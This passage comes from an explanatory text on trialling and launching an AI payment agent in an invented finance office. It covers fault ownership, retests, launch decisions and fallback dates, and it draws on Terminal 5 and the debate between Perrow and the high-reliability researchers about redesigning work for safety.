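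Knight and colleagues also compared these repairs with the hospital's response to incidents involving real patients. Of 1,008 planned actions after such incidents, 62% were forms of communication, such as emails, reminders and talking to the person involved. Only 5% of the repairs after rehearsals were communication, and 55% were new equipment or supplies. The finance office should doubt that an email has fixed a fault, because the clerks may not read it and a new clerk will never receive it.

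### From a list of faults to a launch decision

These experiences suggest that each fault needs one owner with the authority to fix it. If a fault involves two departments, the owner should be a manager above both. In the invented office, the technician can correct a screen, but only the finance director can make other departments name deputies for absent managers.

The office also decides in advance what happens if the deadline passes and the fault remains. The auditor could report it to the finance director the same day and keep the agent away from the affected invoices. The owner should also tell the clerk who found the fault what has happened to it, since people who hear nothing will stop reporting faults.

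Someone other than the owner then retests the repair under the conditions that exposed the fault. One retest may be enough for a change to a screen, but a change in how people work together needs a second one a month later, preferably with different people on duty, because old habits return.

A week before the launch, the office's log might look like this:

| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Retest | State |
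|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval screen hides the bank account | Technician | One week | Clerks compare ten account numbers with suppliers' records | Repaired |
| The stop button lets queued payments leave | Technician | One week | The deputy presses it with 20 test payments waiting | Failed once, then passed |
| Requests wait for absent managers | Finance director | Two weeks | Somebody sends a request to a manager on leave | Two departments still have no deputies |
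| Departing clerks forget to hand over urgent requests | Accounts supervisor | Two weeks | An unannounced rehearsal at shift change, repeated after a month | Passed once; second retest due |

The final decision meeting should include everyone who could stop the launch from working. In this office, that means the supervisor, a clerk chosen by the other clerks, the technician, the auditor and a manager who approves payments. The agent's supplier can answer questions and then leave. BA and BAA each knew things about Terminal 5 that the other needed, and Matthews told MPs that he had not known of any problems in advance.

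The auditor presents the unresolved faults and the pass marks the trial missed before anyone presents the successes. Each person then writes down whether to launch, launch in a reduced form, postpone or abandon the project, and what would change their mind. Writing first makes it harder for people to simply go along with the most senior person. The finance director decides, and records the reasons and any objections.

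In this case, the office could launch without the two departments that have no deputies. Before launching, it must correct every known fault that could cause a severe error. The remaining faults do not fall under this rule because they can delay a payment but cannot send it to the wrong account. If the stop button had failed its second retest, the office would have to postpone the launch.

The finance office should choose a fallback date along with the launch date. BA's next realistic date was six months away, which made any delay extremely expensive. The office may create the same problem if it plans to launch just before the end of the financial year, because nobody will want to change the payment process while preparing the year-end accounts. A launch two months earlier would leave room for a delay of two or three weeks.

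### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

An office that repairs every fault it finds can still have an accident. Charles Perrow, whose theory prompted the Berkeley studies of aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, argued that some systems will produce accidents that nobody can foresee. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and people have little time or slack to intervene.

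Suppose the finance office's agent rejects an invoice because a delivery is incomplete. The supplier's agent automatically sends a corrected invoice under a new number. Meanwhile, a warehouse worker records the missing goods as received, and the office's agent rechecks the first invoice and pays it. It then pays the second as well, because the duplicate check compares only invoice numbers. Both agents, the worker and the check did what they were designed or told to do. If both agents act within seconds, the money may leave before anyone sees the rejection.

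A trial cannot cover every combination of small faults. If 20 things can go slightly wrong, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most will be harmless, but the organisation cannot know which ones are harmful. Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each safeguard can also interact with the other parts.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that these organisations have good records because they train constantly, keep spare staff and equipment, pay attention to small failures, and let the person who best understands a problem decide what to do. On this view, a rehearsal is valuable even if it does not predict the accident, because people learn to respond to surprises. The Apollo controllers' failed exercise, for example, led them to prepare for a whole class of alarms.

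Perrow's supporters can answer that these organisations have been lucky, or that their work is less complex or less tightly coupled than it looks. The dispute is hard to settle because high-reliability researchers can also say that any organisation that has an accident was not truly a high-reliability organisation. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these researchers' conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

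*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both schools for, among other things, using ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. An agent can be reliable, in that it consistently does what its instructions require, and still be unsafe. If it is instructed to take bank details from the latest email, it will pay a fraudster who emails false ones.

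*From hero to hubris* (2010) examines Terminal 5 through both theories, and the opening offers some support for each. Delayed staff, unfamiliar equipment and overloaded software made one another worse while passengers and bags kept arriving, which resembles Perrow's description. But many of the problems were ordinary, and people had warned about some of them. *Terminal 5 Opening* (4NI, 2008) reports that the Transport Committee came to a conclusion closer to the high-reliability view, that better preparation and joint working could and should have prevented the chaos.

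Perrow's argument gives an office that uses an agent a reason to redesign the work. Holding all approved payments until the next morning would loosen the coupling, because a clerk could still cancel both payments in the example above. The office could also reduce complexity by giving the agent fewer tools and forbidding it to negotiate with other agents. If the work requires an agent to act immediately and irreversibly, and a mistake could be disastrous, Perrow's reasoning suggests that the organisation should not use an agent for it, however well the trial went.

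On the high-reliability view, rehearsals should continue after the launch. The office would keep enough clerks to handle a bad day, let any of them pause the agent without justifying it first, and investigate small oddities even when no money was lost. This costs money every month, and managers may be tempted to stop paying after a year without an accident. A one-day hold on payments is cheaper and takes effect whether or not anyone is alert, so the finance office should probably start there. The office would still need practised clerks, because the hold only helps if someone notices a problem before it ends.
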